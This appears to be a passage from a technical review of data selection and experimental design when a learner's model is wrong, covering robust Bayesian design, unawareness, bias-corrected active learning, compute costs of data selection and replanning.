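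One test uses the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², but gives the learner a model that can represent only straight lines. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 4. The curve has a height of 1 at both ends and 3 in the middle. For a straight line, the most informative measurement is always at one end of the range, so a planner that maximises expected information gain measures only at 0 and 4. Every measurement is close to 1, and the learner ends up assigning almost all its probability to lines that are nearly flat at a height of about 1.

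A measurement in the middle would now be the most useful, because a value of 3 where the model predicts 1 would show that no straight line fits. The planner calculates that this measurement would be the least informative, and further measurements at the ends will never reveal the poor fit. The planner's squared error, averaged over the whole range, is 2.13. The best possible straight line, flat at a height of 2.33, has an error of 0.36, and measurements spread randomly over the range would move the planner's line towards it.

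Tang and colleagues divide a learner's error into parts:

total error = error of the best available model + error from not finding that model + an interaction between the two

In the example these are 0.36, 1.78 and 0. The interaction, zero here, can be positive or negative in more complicated models, where a learner's mistakes may add to the model's shortcomings or partly cancel them.

Their remedy first multiplies expected information gain by a term that favours measurements resembling the cases the learner will have to predict. In the test with the curve, this beat both standard Bayesian design and random choice. It did better still when they also favoured places where the learner's model disagreed with a second model, which they trained to fit the same data but differ from the first. The full method also made the best predictions in tests on locating sound sources and timing blood samples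 after a drug dose. In those two tests, however, its measurements were the least representative of any method's, so a learner with a wrong model needs more than a representative sample.

A model can also be wrong about noise. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) gives an example in which a planner has to find two hidden objects from the strength of their signals. When some measurements were corrupted and the model didn't allow for this, standard Bayesian design explored badly and failed to find both. A version that gave less weight to measurements far from the model's predictions found them. Across the paper's experiments, this approach did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

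These remedies can conflict. Giving less weight to surprising measurements protects against faulty instruments, but it would also make a planner discount the value of 3 in the middle of the curve, which was the evidence it most needed. Repeating the measurement would help distinguish the two cases, because a random fault is unlikely to recur but a real bend in the curve will.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) takes a more general approach, choosing the experiment that would still be the most informative if the model were wrong in the worst possible way. Someone must first set a limit on how wrong the model can be, which means judging how far to trust it. Without a limit, the worst case is that the measurements have nothing to do with the question, and then every experiment is equally uninformative.

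Decision theorists study this problem as unawareness. Good's theorem, that free information never hurts an ideal reasoner, holds only if the reasoner can list the possible answers. Galanis (2015) shows in *The value of information under unawareness* that information can have negative value for an agent unaware of some possibilities, even if its probabilities for everything else are correct. Such an agent can misread what it observes and act on the mistake.

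*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2016) defines a value for becoming aware of new possibilities. For the broad classes of decisions it considers, this value and the value of information add up to a constant, so the more an agent would gain from greater awareness, the less it gains from information. Since a planner can't calculate the value of possibilities it doesn't know about, it will tend to use its whole budget on questions it already knows how to ask. One way around this is to reserve some of the budget for measurements the model did not choose and check whether the results fit its predictions, which doesn't require anyone to name the missing possibility in advance.

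### Data that confirm the forecast

A planner can also go wrong when the correct hypothesis is among those it considers. Suppose it predicts that training on a batch of textbook pages will raise a model's score by 5 points and that a batch of forum posts will raise it by 2, when the real gains are 5 and 8. The planner always chooses textbooks, and each batch brings the expected 5 points. Every forecast it tests is correct, so it never discovers its error about forum posts.

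If the planner had instead overrated the forum posts, it would have tried them and discovered the mistake. A planner therefore tends to discover its overestimates by acting on them, but its underestimates can last indefinitely. Checking the highest-rated choices, as LM2LM does, corrects only overestimates. A planner has to try some things it expects to be poor to find its underestimates, which is one reason MAGELLAN keeps choosing a fifth of its goals at random.

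How well a random share works depends on the size of the budget. Suppose a tenth of the available reactions belong to a kind that a chemist's model wrongly dismisses. If the chemist has a budget of fifty experiments and picks five of them at random, the chance that at least one tests that kind of reaction is 41%. With twenty random picks the chance is 88%, but they use 40% of the budget.

Choosing data also distorts a system's measurement of its own progress. A learner that picks unusual or difficult examples will do worse on them than on ordinary ones, so its average loss on the chosen examples gives a misleading picture of its loss in general. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show how to correct this by giving each chosen example a weight. For the m-th of M examples chosen from a pool of N, the weight is

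1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where q is the probability with which the learner picked that example from those remaining. If the learner picks at random, every weight is 1. If it labels only one example, the weight simplifies to 1 / (N × q).

Suppose a pool has eight ordinary examples with a loss of 1 and two unusual ones with a loss of 6, so the true average loss is 2. A learner labels one example, picking each ordinary one with probability 0.05 and each unusual one with probability 0.30. Without weights, its expected estimate of the average loss is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4, twice the true value. Weighting ordinary examples by 2 and unusual ones by one third corrects the estimate to 2, whichever example the learner picks.

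The correction is perfect here because the learner picked each example with a probability proportional to its loss. A real learner doesn't know the losses in advance, so its corrected estimate is right only on average, but the estimate varies less as the probabilities get closer to this ideal. The correction also requires every example in the pool to have some chance of selection. A learner that always takes the highest-scoring example doesn't meet this requirement, but it can do so by occasionally choosing at random.

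Removing the bias does not always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that training with the weights clearly improved straight-line fits to actively chosen data. But when they trained neural networks to classify small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, the weights usually made the network slightly worse, even though they removed the bias.

Their explanation is that two errors had been partly cancelling out. A neural network can fit its training examples much more closely than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new examples. Selecting difficult examples to train on raises the training loss, which offsets some of that underestimate. Correcting only for the selection leaves the underestimate in place. A straight line can't overfit much, so the correction removed most of its total error.

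The resulting advice is to think carefully before using the weights to train a network, but to use them freely when testing one, because testing doesn't involve overfitting. A planner needs to test itself to compare what it learned with what it expected to learn. It can either label a random sample and set it aside for testing, or test itself on the examples it chose and apply the weights.

### When choosing takes more computing than it saves

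Even an accurate score may not be worth the computing needed to produce it. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) fine-tuned over 600 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted the computing used both to score the data and to train the models.

The selection methods ranged from matching words in the training examples with words in the target task, which takes almost no computing, to comparing gradients. Scoring an example by perplexity requires running the model on it once. Calculating its gradient takes about three times as much computing, which is about as much as training on it. A selection method has to score the whole pool, even if the model then trains on only a small part of it.

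The table applies these figures to a system that trains on the best five examples from a pool of 100. One unit is one run of the model on one example.

| Scoring method | Scoring | Training | Random examples the system could train on instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | about 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 15 | 38 |
| Gradients | 300 | 15 | 105 |
| Gradients from a model a tenth of the size | 30 | 15 | 15 |

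Scoring every example in a pool with gradients from a full-sized model takes as much computing as training on the whole pool. Selecting five examples out of 100 this way is therefore worthwhile only if the model learns more from those five than from all 100.

The experimental results matched this arithmetic. For a fixed amount of training data, gradient scores gave the best results, so they identified useful examples. But once Yin and Rush counted the compute used for scoring, simple methods did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Scoring by perplexity or gradients became worthwhile only for the 70-billion-parameter model, when a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring. The researchers estimate that the trained model needs to be about five times as large as the scoring model for perplexity scoring to be worthwhile, and about ten times as large for gradient scoring.

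A system can also save computation by calculating gradients for the pool once and reusing them to select data for many tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, gradient selection matched the best of the other methods after ten tasks and beat them after twenty. These results come from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and newer methods that keep gradients from ordinary training could lower the threshold at which gradient selection is worthwhile. The trade-off is also very different when data are expensive to collect, as GUILD's robot demonstrations are.

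A simulation should also be compared with spending the same budget on trying things directly. Tomaszewski, whose networks learned to predict the effects of switching off their own parts, tested whether those predictions led to better decisions. Choosing changes by the predictions cut the average shortfall from the best available choice by 32% compared with choosing at random, but it did not significantly beat a simple policy based on remembered measurements. For repairing damaged image classifiers, the predictions helped on pictures of clothing, but on a harder set of photographs they did no better than spending the same budget on trying repairs.

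### Short plans and frequent replanning

Longer plans give a planner more chances to be misled by its own errors. With twenty options at each step, there are 3.2 million possible five-step plans. If all the plans are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an average overestimate of about 5.1 for the best-looking plan, compared with 1.9 for the best-looking of twenty single options. Plans that share steps also share errors, which lowers the overestimate, but the error in each score usually grows with plan length.

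Looking only one step ahead avoids this but brings back the failures of greedy choice. A compromise is to plan several steps, carry out only the first, and plan again with the real result, as Palafox and colleagues' agents do. The planner can still account for items that are useful only together, but it never acts on the later steps of an old forecast. Direct evidence is lacking on how many steps such plans should cover.

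LM2LM provides some evidence on how quickly forecasts go out of date. With fixed records, the predictor correctly judged whether a proposal was better or worse than its group's average 78% of the time at step 16, but only 52% at step 64. Delay was also harmful, as the NanoChat change peaked at 45% of proposals when the first round of checks caught it and at 80% when only the second round did. Lin and colleagues did not compare intervals between checks, so their results support checking repeatedly but don't show how often to do it.

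A planner that tests only the skill it is practising can miss an unexpected side effect of the training data, however often it tests. Replanning also depends on being able to undo a bad step, so a system that updates its own weights should keep a copy of the old ones until it has tested the new version on both old and new skills.
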